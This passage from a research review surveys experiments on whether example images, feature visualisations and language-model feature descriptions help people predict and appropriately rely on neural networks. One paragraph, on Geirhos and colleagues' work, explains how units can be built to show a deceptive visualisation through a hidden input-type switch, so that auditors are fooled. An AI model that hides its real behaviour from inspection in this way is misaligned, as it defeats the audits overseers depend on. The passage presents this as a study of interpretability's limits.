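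Always giving the true answer would have scored nearly 90%, but these participants mostly didn't know it. Their scores suggest that 20 examples with feedback taught them little about either classifier. They also make it more likely that the 69.7% in Hase and Bansal's study was largely due to what people already knew about film reviews and incomes, although the two tests differ too much to be sure.

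Arora and colleagues argue that predicting the output is a very demanding test, because a person may learn a few of the classifier's associations without knowing how they combine. They therefore also asked participants to edit reviews to make the classifier less confident. People who had seen the linear model's word weights during training lowered its confidence by an average of 8.9 points in the test, compared with 5.9 points for those who had not. Their predictions were hardly more accurate, at 54.5%.

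### Belief projection in numbers

Yang and colleagues had the opposite problem, because their participants could recognise many of the pictures. The 631 people in the final sample each predicted how a version of ResNet-50 had classified 150 photographs. The network had classified 50 correctly and 100 incorrectly. For each photograph it got wrong, participants chose between the true category and the network's answer.

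Someone who recognises every photograph and assumes that the network does too will match it on all 50 correct classifications and none of the 100 errors. This is pure belief projection, and it scores

50 / 150 = 33%

People who saw no explanations predicted about 43 of the network's 50 correct answers and 32 of its 100 errors, a fidelity of 49.8%.

They did better than 33% partly because the categories included ones that many people can't tell apart, such as Yorkshire terriers and silky terriers. Someone who has to guess between the two will match the network half the time, even when the network is wrong. Seven raters judged how familiar each pair of categories was. Yang and colleagues report that the gap between predicting correct answers and predicting errors widened as the categories became more familiar, as we would expect if people give their own answer when they have one and guess otherwise.

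Helpful examples and saliency maps raised fidelity to 55.0%. On average, each person correctly predicted about 11 more of the classifier's errors and three fewer of its correct answers. People still missed more than half of the errors, even though the instructions warned them that the "robot" sometimes makes mistakes.

### What the examples contributed

The examples did not cause the improvement in predicting errors. Yang and colleagues tested 15 combinations of category names, examples and saliency maps, and used regression to separate their effects. Overall, examples did not significantly improve people's predictions, either when the network was right (*p* = .11) or when it was wrong (*p* = .49). Saliency maps made people better at predicting errors and worse at predicting correct answers, as in the combined result.

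When the network was right, helpful examples multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about 2.2 compared with "random" ones, which would raise a 75% chance to about 87%. When the network was wrong, they made no significant difference (*p* = .08).

The name "random" is slightly misleading, because Yang and colleagues used a simulated learner to choose the examples. This learner sees two photographs from each category and estimates how likely each category is for the test photograph. With the helpful sets, the simulated learner gave the network's answer a probability above 0.8. With the random sets, this probability was spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of them pointed the simulated learner towards the wrong answer. Helpful examples may therefore have worked better partly because they excluded misleading ones.

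A separate group of participants saw a test photograph with two pairs of examples and chose the pair they thought had influenced the AI more. They chose the helpful pair over a truly random pair only 53% of the time, so they could barely tell the difference.

Examples helped most when the network was right about categories unfamiliar to the participants. A person who doesn't know what a silky terrier looks like can learn from two photographs and then give the correct answer, which is also the network's. The person may have learned more about terriers than about the network, even though fidelity improves.

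A larger problem with treating this as a test of learning from examples is that the program used the network's answer to choose new examples for every test photograph. In the barn trial, where the network answered "Flagpole", the program looked for photographs that would make its simulated learner answer "Flagpole" too. These might be flagpoles that resemble the barn photograph and barns that don't. A participant could then match the network's answer by choosing the category whose examples look more like the test photograph, without knowing how the network works.

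The same participant would have no such help with a new photograph, because the program needs the network's answer before it can choose the examples. The experiment therefore measures whether examples can convey an answer the program already has, not whether people can learn from one fixed set and generalise to new cases, as participants had to do in Hase and Bansal's forward test. The examples did surprisingly little to help people predict errors, given that they pointed towards the network's answer even when it was wrong. Participants seem to have trusted their own view of a familiar picture over four photographs that suggested a different answer.

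### Examples chosen for a particular user

Yang and colleagues used the same simulated learner for everybody. Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *I-CEE*, adapt the examples to what each user already knows. Their method works in three steps:

1. It finds a set of concepts in the network's internal representations, 64 for real photographs.
2. It asks the user to label some images, and estimates from the answers how well the user can apply each concept.
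3. It uses these estimates to simulate the user, and picks the training images that should teach them most.

The value of a training image *x* in the last step is

*g*(*y* | *x*) − *g*(*y* | *x*, *e*)

where *g* is the simulated user's confidence in the network's label *y*, and *e* is a saliency map that keeps only the regions the network relied on. The value is high if the simulated user becomes less confident when the map hides the rest of the image. This idea comes from research on hypercorrection, the finding that people learn most from being corrected when they were sure of a wrong answer.

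In a simulation, one artificial user sorted objects by colour and another by shape. The colour user learned much more from examples chosen for it than from examples chosen for the shape user. Rong and colleagues then tested the method on 100 people. Half saw 20 examples chosen by I-CEE, and half saw 20 chosen by an adapted version of Bayesian Teaching. Both groups saw the network's labels and saliency maps, then predicted its labels for 15 new images with the 20 examples still in view. Unlike in Yang and colleagues' experiment, the examples were the same for every test image, so people had to generalise from them.

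With German road signs, the I-CEE group's accuracy was 11.5% higher (*p* = .007). With birds, the two groups did about equally well overall. On the six bird photographs that the network got wrong, the I-CEE group predicted 46.3% of the network's answers and the other group 40.3%. If all the answers were independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. Since the overall scores were similar, the I-CEE group probably did slightly worse on the nine photographs that the network got right. Yang and colleagues also found this trade-off.

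The road-sign result is clearer, but it may not reveal much about the network. The network classified 99% of these signs correctly, so anyone who could tell the four types apart would predict it almost perfectly. Before the test, participants had studied the four types as if they were only two. Rong and colleagues explain that I-CEE chose examples that distinguished all four, while Bayesian Teaching chose examples informative about only two. The I-CEE group may therefore have predicted better because it had learned the road signs better.

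The warm-up also means the experiment did not test personalised examples. The warm-up was meant to make participants reason like one imagined user, for whom Rong and colleagues had already chosen the examples. The method did not estimate anyone's real expertise, and everyone in the I-CEE group saw the same 20 examples for each data set. Rong and colleagues say future work should find out how to estimate expertise from a few answers from a real user.

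### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI agent in a car-racing game rather than a classifier. Two groups of 25 people tried to anticipate the agent's behaviour in familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and only one group saw prototypes. The prototypes helped people anticipate when the agent would fail, without making them more confident overall. This is encouraging because belief projection tends to make people miss a model's failures. Prototypes that people had picked by hand were at most slightly better than those the method selected.

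*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) tests explanations of a bird classifier that use prototypes of bird parts. Participants choose a species, and the researchers score the answer separately against the true species and the classifier's prediction, so recognising the bird doesn't count as predicting the classifier. On a four-point scale, participants' confidence averaged 2.95 when they were correct and 2.32 when they were not. However, participants see an explanation of the decision they are predicting, so a good score may mean only that the explanation conveyed the answer.

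In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), 98 people saw a model's prediction with three nearest neighbours and judged whether the prediction was correct. Because they had already seen the model's output, this measures how well people catch errors, not how well they predict the output. Participants in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) did have to predict the output. They learned from curves with feedback and were then tested on curves without it. But the researchers varied the accuracy of the heatmaps drawn on the curves, not the choice of curves, so the experiment doesn't show which examples teach best.

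Other researchers have replaced the human learners with language models, as in *ConSim* (2025). According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, they do this because human studies are hard to scale up.

### Comparing the scores

The table brings together the main results. "True-label score" is what someone would get by always giving the true answer.

| Study | What learners received | True-label score | Baseline | Score | Gain |
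|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, animal groups | Prototypes and criticisms | 100% | 55% (random photographs) | 87.5% | +32.5 points |
| Hase and Bansal, forward | Prototype explanations of 16 examples | 50% | 69.7% (the 16 examples alone) | about 67% | −2.6 points |
| Hase and Bansal, counterfactual | Prototype explanation of the original input | – | 63.1% (original input and output) | about 73% | +9.5 points |
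| Arora and colleagues, BERT model | 20 reviews with feedback and editing | about 90% | – | 57.1% | – |
| Yang and colleagues | Helpful examples and saliency maps | 33% | 49.8% (no explanation) | 55.0% | +5.2 points |
| Rong and colleagues, road signs | 20 I-CEE examples with saliency maps | about 99% | Bayesian Teaching | – | +11.5% |
| Rong and colleagues, birds the network got wrong | 20 I-CEE examples with saliency maps | 0% | 40.3% (Bayesian Teaching) | 46.3% | +6.0 points |

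These studies can't be ranked fairly by score. The highest score comes from a task without a classifier, in which anyone who knew the animals could score perfectly. Hase and Bansal's 69.7% and Yang and colleagues' 55.0% exceed the true-label scores by similar amounts, 20 and 22 points. If Yang and colleagues' network had been right on half of the photographs, as the classifier was on half of the cases in Hase and Bansal's test, participants who behaved the same way would have scored about 61% with explanations and 59% without, a gain of about 2.5 points instead of 5.2.

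The accuracy expected from guessing also depends on the number of options. It is about 17% with six groups of animals, 25% with four species of bird and 50% with two kinds of hotel review, so the 46.3% for birds is further above chance than the 57.1% for hotel reviews. Some participants could also look at the examples while they answered, but others had to rely on memory.

The studies can't be ranked by gain either, because each measures gain from a different starting point. Hase and Bansal's baseline already includes 16 examples, so a gain of zero would not mean that examples are useless. Rong and colleagues compare two ways of choosing examples, and one could beat the other even if neither were better than showing no examples.

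No study in the table compares how well people who studied a fixed set of examples and people who saw none predict a classifier's outputs on new inputs. Yang and colleagues had a group without examples but chose new examples for each photograph. Hase and Bansal, Arora and colleagues, and Rong and colleagues used fixed examples but showed every participant some.

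## Experiments on predicting single units inside a network

A neural network consists of many small parts, called *units*, each of which produces a number, its *activation*, for every input. In networks that process photographs, researchers usually count a channel as one unit. A channel scans the whole picture for some pattern, and averaging its responses gives a single number. Nobody chooses what a unit will respond to, because that emerges during training. Researchers therefore search a large collection of photographs for the ones that activate the unit most, and look for what they have in common. If the top nine all show steering wheels, that suggests the unit responds to steering wheels.

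This is an exemplar-based explanation of one unit instead of a whole classifier. A photograph of a steering wheel usually shows a dashboard too, so viewers can't tell which of them the unit responds to. Some researchers therefore use synthetic images made by *feature visualisation*, in which a program starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation. In theory, the resulting image contains only what the unit responds to.

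### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether example images help people predict what activates a unit. Participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The units came from Inception V1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 92% of the time when the reference images were photographs and 82% of the time when they were synthetic. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

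This design avoids some problems of the classifier experiments. The references depend only on the unit, whereas Yang and colleagues' program chose examples using the network's answer to each question. Belief projection is also less of a problem, because people have no opinion about how a hidden unit should respond to a photograph. The condition without references shows how much the references contributed.

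In a second experiment, with 23 people, participants were again more accurate with photographs than with synthetic images (91% against 72%). People who knew about such networks did no better than people who didn't. When the only reference was one strongly activating image, accuracy was 73% for photographs and about 65% for synthetic images. Adding the least activating images tended to help, and three participants said these images were important to their decisions.

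However, the test photographs came from the top and bottom of the unit's range, because Borowski and colleagues wanted to measure the best performance people could reach. People can pass such a test with a partly wrong understanding. Suppose we tested someone's understanding of the bank's cut-off of 62 with two applicants, one scoring 3 and the other 98. Anyone who knew that higher scores are better would pick the right one, even if they thought the cut-off was 30. So we can't infer much from the 92% about whether people understood the middle of the range. For some of the harder units, the researchers were surprised that participants had found the right photograph and could not explain how.

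### What goes with a response and what causes it

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made the two test images almost identical. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered part of it with a plain square. A program tried the square in every position and kept the versions with the highest and lowest activation. In this form of counterfactual simulation, participants had to say which version activated the unit more, meaning which square hid the less important part of the photograph.

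The study recruited 323 crowd workers. They were right 66% to 67% of the time with nine photographs as references, 67% with synthetic images (68% in the paper's abstract), and 60% without references.

That last figure is above chance because people can guess sensibly without knowing anything about the unit. Someone who assumes that the unit responds to the main object, and so picks the version where that object is easier to see, gets 63%. So does someone who picks the version where the square hides the plainer area, such as a patch of sky. References therefore improved on these simple rules by at most about four points. Compared with no references, photographs raised accuracy by about 42 points in the first test and six or seven in this one.

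Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes. The photographs it responds to most strongly all show dogs, so a learner concludes that it responds to dogs' faces. If the test photographs are a dog and a lorry, the learner correctly picks the dog. But if one square covers the dog's eyes and another covers its snout, the learner can't tell which square affects the response more. The first test only requires people to know what tends to appear when the unit responds strongly, while the second requires them to know which part causes the response.

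This probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 92% to 67%. Two versions of one photograph can have similar activations, and people tended to do better when the activations differed more. They also didn't see the least activating images this time. Lack of effort seems an unlikely explanation, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher.

Zimmermann and colleagues also gave some participants photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch. Accuracy stayed at the same level, though the blurring should have helped a lot if the only problem were that eyes and snouts appear together. Perhaps people couldn't tell what mattered within the patch. Some units may also respond to something for which people have no concept. The references and test images for one easy unit all had a yellow-and-black pattern, but the researchers could find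 no clear feature in those for a hard unit.

### Units with the same extremes

Two simple, hypothetical units illustrate the dog example with numbers. Both receive the same two inputs, *E* for how visible the eyes are and *S* for how visible the snout is, each between 0 and 1. The first unit computes 0.9*E* + 0.1*S* and the second computes 0.1*E* + 0.9*S*.

| Image | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
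| No eyes, no snout | 0 | 0 |
| Eyes and snout | 1 | 1 |
| Eyes only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Snout only | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both units have the same most and least activating images. Someone who sees only these two images can't tell the units apart, even though they respond in opposite ways to the other two.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proved a general version of this. Their observer knows which input gives the highest activation, which gives the lowest, and what those two activations are. From this information, the observer makes a prediction *p*(*x*) for every other input *x*, by any method they like. The theorem states that for every unit *f* there is another unit *f*′ with exactly the same extremes for which

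max over *x* of |*f*′(*x*) − *p*(*x*)| ≥ (highest activation − lowest activation) / 2

So an observer who reads one unit correctly would misread another. An observer who always guesses the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range, and the theorem means that no method can guarantee a smaller error. A second theorem shows that the observer isn't guaranteed to tell whether an activation is closer to the top or the bottom of the range.

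With a few exceptions, these results hold for arbitrary functions, for functions that only rise as their inputs rise, and for neural networks, including trained ones. If the activation is constant or depends linearly on a single input, two points are enough to determine it. If the activation changes slowly enough as the input changes, the observer can at least tell which extreme it is closer to.

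How much this theorem matters for real units depends on its assumptions. The observer sees one input from each end of the range, whereas participants in the first test saw nine. More examples would help if the function changes slowly, but not if it is unrestricted, because it can still take any value on all the other inputs. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so one badly predicted input is enough, even if it is a noise pattern that would never appear in a real photograph. The misread unit only has to be possible, so it may not exist in any network. The theorem is therefore compatible with 92% accuracy, because it shows only that the examples can't guarantee correct predictions on every input.

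Geirhos and colleagues also built misleading units. One responds to feathers in photographs, but its synthetic image shows a doughnut. A small added classifier detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image and switches between the two behaviours. Using this method, they changed the synthetic images for every unit in a network's last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A dishonest developer could use the same method to fool an auditor who relied on synthetic images.

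An ordinary network may process synthetic images and photographs differently even without such a switch. In the first two thirds of Inception V1's layers, activations for synthetic images and photographs of the same class were about as dissimilar as activations for photographs of different classes. This may help explain why people in Borowski and colleagues' test predicted responses to photographs less accurately from synthetic images than from other photographs. These experiments all used an older way of making synthetic images. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) has since introduced a method that works better on large modern networks.

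### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether larger networks, which have room to give each feature its own unit, are easier to understand unit by unit. The study used 767 units from nine image networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about a million.

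With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for every network. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest, and the newest designs were slightly harder. A thirteenfold increase in size brought no improvement, but even the largest of these networks is tiny by 2026 standards, so the study can't show what happens at today's scale.

The same study also tested less extreme photographs. In the standard test, the strongly activating photograph ranked between about 181st and 200th out of roughly a million. For two of the networks, the researchers replaced it with one from the 99th percentile, around rank 10,000. They replaced the weakly activating photograph with a similarly less extreme one and did not change the references. Accuracy dropped sharply, to near chance with synthetic references. With photographs as references, it kept falling at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

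The harder test would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at its very strongest and to something else below that. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tailed off smoothly. This makes such a split less likely, though what the unit responds to could still change gradually. The units that people read best at the extremes were not reliably the ones they read best in the harder test. A name based on a unit's top nine photographs therefore may not fit the rest of its range.

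### One neuron, three meanings

The top examples also depend on which collection the researcher searches. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activate individual neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, and those from a collection of novels described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

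Each set of sentences looks like good evidence on its own, but different sets can show different patterns for the same neuron. Two annotators read the top ten sentences for 25 randomly chosen neurons, and both found a pattern in 80% of cases, compared with 14% for sentences picked at random. Across four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

Even more worryingly, both annotators found patterns in 82% of the top sentences for random directions. A direction is a weighted mix of all the neurons, and Bolukbasi and colleagues drew the weights at random, so there was no reason to expect these directions to represent anything. Finding a pattern in a neuron's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the neuron has a meaning.

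They attribute much of this to BERT representing similar sentences by similar activations, with each collection of sentences in its own region. The ten northernmost households in a country probably live near each other and share a dialect, but "north" doesn't mean that dialect, and the ten northernmost households in another country would share a different one. Similarly, the sentences furthest along any direction are often close together, so they have something in common.

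Some neurons had a more consistent meaning. For instance, the word "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 rose. But such trends often held only within one collection. In the novels, 27% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, but only 7.4% did so in both the novels and the Wikipedia sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several collections. The experiments with photographs took all their reference and test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so people could score well with an interpretation that holds only for ImageNet.

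### Describing the features of language models

Many researchers think single neurons are the wrong thing to interpret, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero for any given word. Each position in the list is a *feature*, and researchers hope that each feature has one meaning.

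A model can have millions of features, too many for people to study. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000. At that rate, a million features would cost about $3.6 million. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) put the cost of having a language model describe a million features at $200, excluding any testing.

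*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) traces the procedure to a system that OpenAI published in 2023. One language model reads text excerpts that activate a feature and writes a description of the feature. A second model uses only this description to predict which new excerpts will activate the feature. The first model is the learner, and it has to put its hypothesis into words, so anyone can check it.

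Researchers at first tended to show the learner only the excerpts that activated a feature most strongly. Paulo and colleagues compared this with sampling excerpts from the whole range of activations, using more than 500 features. Their test included equal numbers of excerpts from each tenth of the range, plus excerpts that did not activate the feature. On average, sampling the whole range gave better descriptions. Descriptions based on the strongest examples were narrower, so they were better at excluding inactive excerpts but missed many of the weaker activations.

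Two of their features show how either choice can go wrong. Each score is the percentage of excerpts that the second model classified correctly, and guessing would get 50%.

| Feature | Description from the strongest examples | Score | Description from the whole range | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Buffer" | A buffer that separates or protects things | 74% | Buffers, zones and cushions, but also "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 93% |
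| Food | Food, or events with food, often leftovers | 89% | Words near prepositions and articles that signal possession or quantity | 54% |

For the first feature, the weaker examples suggest that the spelling matters as well as the idea of protection, which the strongest examples don't reveal. For the second, the weaker examples seem to have hidden a pattern that was clear in the strongest ones. Weaker activations improve descriptions on average, but a teacher who always includes them will sometimes make a description worse.

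By 2026 researchers had widely adopted sampling across the whole range of activation strengths, which *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes as typical. *DECODE* (2026) takes five examples from each of four bands of activation strength, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines up to ten of the strongest examples with five from each quarter of the range. This combination seems sensible given the food feature, because it includes the clearest cases.

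A learner who sees only active examples can still write a description that is too broad. Suppose a feature responds to "bank" only in texts about money. The description "the word 'bank'" fits every active example. It also passes most tests, because a random inactive excerpt is unlikely to contain the word. An excerpt about a river bank would expose the mistake. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes harder tests like this, using excerpts that activate a similar feature but not the one being described. These excerpts work like near misses, but they appear only after the learner has written the description.

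### How stable are the descriptions?

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, examined whether a feature's score depends on the feature or on the way researchers measure it. They repeated the procedure with different text collections, different random draws of active examples and different language models. For each run, they ranked about 250 features by how well the descriptions predicted their activations.

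With a new sample from the same collection, the ten best features on three of the four measures overlapped with the previous ten about as much as two random lists of ten from 250 features would, which is 0.4 features on average. Someone who picked the ten "most interpretable" features on one of those measures would therefore probably get an almost entirely different list from another sample. The average score across all features stayed fairly stable, so the problem is easy to miss.

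This resembles the BERT result, except that the BERT neurons seemed to have new meanings in each collection. In this study, the descriptions remained similar by automatic measures even when their scores changed a lot, so much of the instability may come from the scoring. Some variation between collections is legitimate, because a feature for computer code has little to respond to in Wikipedia. But that can't explain the changes between draws from one collection, or between two collections of general web text. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the draw before reaching conclusions.

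*FADE* (2025) found that more examples and stronger language models improve descriptions, but it also warns against relying on a single score. A more direct test is to write new text that fits the description and check whether it activates the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tried this with a feature described as web development instructions, and the new text did not activate it at all. The feature turned out to be about the programming language Dart.

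Newer systems make such checks part of the learning. *SAGE* (2025) proposes several descriptions of a feature, tests each one and revises them, partly because a single attempt tends to miss features that respond to more than one pattern. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) let an AI agent write prompts to distinguish between competing descriptions, and the resulting descriptions were better than those written in a single attempt. The agent can choose its own test cases, which Borowski and colleagues' participants could not do.

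A description that predicts every activation of a feature may still leave out how the feature affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. For such a feature, examples of the model's output with the feature switched on would be more informative than examples of text that activates it.

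Most of this work uses language models as both learners and examiners, so it gives little evidence of what people would learn from the same examples. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested people, using a structured language for patterns in text in place of free descriptions. Its user studies found that this language helped people build accurate mental models of the features. But the participants learned from descriptions. Nobody seems to have adapted the test with two photographs to language-model features, by showing people only example excerpts and then having them choose between two new ones.

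## Experiments on when people trust or overrule a model

Someone who can predict a model perfectly may still not know when to follow it. Suppose a person answers 90% of music questions correctly but only 50% of plant questions, and an AI gets 70% right on both topics. The person should overrule the AI on music and defer to it on plants. On a test split evenly between the topics, each would score 70% alone, but together they could score 80%. A botanist who knows little about music should do the opposite with the same AI.

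So the learner needs to know where the AI makes more mistakes than they do, which fidelity doesn't measure. Researchers look instead at what people do with the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes when a person answers first and then sees advice:

| First answer | AI's advice | Person keeps their answer | Person changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
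| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

If a person and the AI agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. Good results also don't show that a person knows when to rely on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people can do well by following everything an accurate system recommends, but reserves "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell its correct recommendations from its incorrect ones.

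### Teaching people when to defer

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, proposed training people with examples before they start working with an AI. Their simulated learner begins with a prior, which here is a habit such as asking the AI whenever they feel unsure. From each teaching example, the learner takes a local rule: in cases similar enough to this one, do what would have been best here. Example *i* applies to a new case *z* if

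*K*(*z*, *z*ᵢ) > *γ*ᵢ

where *K* measures similarity and *γ*ᵢ sets how far the lesson extends, which they call its radius. If several examples apply, they vote, and more similar examples count for more. If none applies, the learner falls back on the prior.

Suppose a learner has seen the AI fail on a question about grasses and succeed on one about a senator, and then gets a question about a botanist who ran for parliament. If this question has a similarity of 0.6 to the first example and 0.5 to the second, and both examples apply, the vote for answering without the AI is 0.6/1.1, or 55%. A question about video games resembles neither example, so the learner does whatever they would have done before training.

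Mozannar and colleagues based this learner on psychological research suggesting that people make complex decisions by recalling similar experiences. Unlike the learners in most machine teaching theory, it never looks for a general rule behind the examples.

To choose examples, the teacher needs a collection of cases with known answers and an estimate of how often the person and the AI get each one wrong. It marks each case "defer" if the person's expected error is at least as large as the AI's, and "answer yourself" otherwise. It then works greedily:

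1. It starts with no examples.
2. For each case and each possible radius, it calculates how many mistakes the simulated learner would make after seeing that example.
3. It adds the example and radius that reduce mistakes the most, and repeats from step 2.

By this measure, an example is useless if the learner would have made the right decisions without it, even if it teaches them a lot about the AI. If the person in the opening example already answers music questions without help, the teacher should choose examples about plants.

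The teacher can also require that all the cases within a radius call for the same action. Mozannar and colleagues proved that the greedy method then reduces mistakes by at least 63% as much as the best set of the same size would.

People can't see a radius, so the teacher conveys it with two more contrasting examples. One is the least similar case that is still inside the region, and the other is a case at its edge that calls for the opposite action. The pair works like the applicants who scored 61 and 62 in the bank example. The person also sees the most important words in the region, then writes down a lesson about when to use the AI.

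In simulations with learners who deferred too much, 30 examples brought accuracy to within 6.4 percentage points of the best possible. The gap was only slightly larger (6.9 points) when the teacher didn't know the learner's prior. When the teacher didn't know where the learner made mistakes, the gap was 13.5 points, not much smaller than the 16.7 points without teaching. This makes the method harder to use in practice, because an employer would need a record of each person's mistakes before training them.

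### Nine lessons about an AI

Mozannar and colleagues then tested the method on crowd workers, without using any information about the workers' abilities. Participants read Wikipedia passages and either answered a question about them or let an AI answer. The researchers had deleted a helpful sentence from each passage to make the AI worth using.

The researchers first examined a leading question-answering model but found only a few small regions where it did badly, so they simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. Every correct lesson then had the form "the AI is good (or bad) at this topic", which let the researchers check people's lessons. This design also made the lessons much simpler than those a real model would require.

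Fifty people worked through nine teaching examples, each from a different topic, and then answered 15 test questions without feedback. During the test, they could reread their lessons but could not see the AI's answer before deferring to it. Another 50 people had no training but could see the AI's answers.

Of the 50 people in the trained group, 25 wrote accurate lessons. Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong thing, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. In a third group of 50, who learned from examples chosen with LIME and saw no contrasting pairs, only 14 people wrote accurate lessons.

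The scores below measure how well the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Group | All questions | Questions given to the AI | Questions people answered themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, accurate lessons | 62.8 | 53.4 | 73.9 |
| Trained, inaccurate lessons | 53.5 | 50.0 | 60.6 |
| Everyone trained | 58.2 | 50.7 | 67.6 |
| Untrained, saw the AI's answers | 57.6 | 57.8 | 57.6 |

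People who wrote accurate lessons scored about nine points higher than those who wrote inaccurate ones (*p* = .01). The lessons may not have caused the difference, since careful readers probably write better lessons and better answers.

The table partly supports this worry. The AI was right on seven of the 15 questions, so someone who deferred at random would score about 47 on the questions they gave it. People with accurate lessons scored 53.4, with a margin of error of 6.7, so they were barely better than random at choosing which questions to give it. The two topics without a teaching example don't explain the low score, because these people scored only 51.4 on the questions they gave the AI from the nine topics they had studied. Even with the correct lesson on the screen, they often gave the AI questions it was bound to get wrong. Most of their advantage came from the questions they answered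 themselves.

### Stating the regions in words

Half the participants couldn't describe the regions correctly, so in a follow-up, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) had a language model describe them. The model wrote each description from 15 cases inside the region and five outside it. A program then looked for an outside case that fit the description well and an inside case that fit it badly, and the model revised the description to exclude the outside case and cover the inside one.

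One region contained photographs of empty highways at night. The first description omitted that the roads were empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. The example of a busy city street at night revealed this, much as a near miss would, and the final description mentioned the lack of traffic.

The researchers tested this training on people who had to decide whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light. People and the AI were about equally good at this:

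| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with the AI, no training | 77.2% |
| People with the AI, examples and feedback only | 80.4% |
| People with the AI, full training with descriptions | 82.6% |

The full training beat no training (*p* = .042 after correction for multiple comparisons), but it is less clear that the descriptions made the difference. The group that had only examples and feedback scored 2.2 points lower than the fully trained group, a gap that could be due to chance with groups of 50. The program also used a different method to find that group's regions.

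The training made no difference on multiple-choice exam questions. People scored 52.8% alone, and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, scored 72.9%. Together they scored 75.0% without training and 74.4% with it. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations already helped people, because the explanations often expressed uncertainty.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) also had mixed results with a language model. Teaching people the model's failure patterns helped them anticipate failures in ten subjects but made them worse at it in four. One difficulty was recognising which pattern a question falls under, which learners must do even when the patterns are well described.

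### Rules, examples and wrong advice

People more often get explanations along with a model's advice than in a training course. In *Evaluating XAI* (2021), van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues compared explaining advice with rules and explaining it with examples. Healthy volunteers imagined they had diabetes and, with advice from a fictitious system, had to choose a higher or lower insulin dose than usual based on three facts about their day.

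Two experiments, with 45 people each, studied understanding and then decisions. Some participants saw a rule, for example that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose above 30. Others saw two past situations, such as a day at 7 degrees when the same advice had proved correct and a day at 31 degrees when different advice had proved correct. A control group saw only the advice.

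| Measure | Rules, compared with no explanation | Examples, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the fact that decided the advice | Better | No clear difference |
| Predicting the advice in new situations | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Rating of their own understanding | Higher | No clear difference |
| Following the advice | More often | More often |
| Choosing the correct dose | No clear difference | No clear difference |

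The examples may have taught little because they fit too many possible rules. Days at 7 and 31 degrees fit a cut-off anywhere in between, and participants saw only 18 situations in which several different facts could matter. The task was also fairly intuitive. People without explanations named the deciding fact nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing, so explanations had less room to help.

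In the second experiment, the system was wrong a third of the time, which participants learned from feedback during training. They still followed its advice more often when it came with an explanation. Examples had a somewhat larger effect than rules, but the difference was not significant (*p* = .068). The two past situations used as examples always showed advice that had turned out well, so they contained no evidence of the system's failures.

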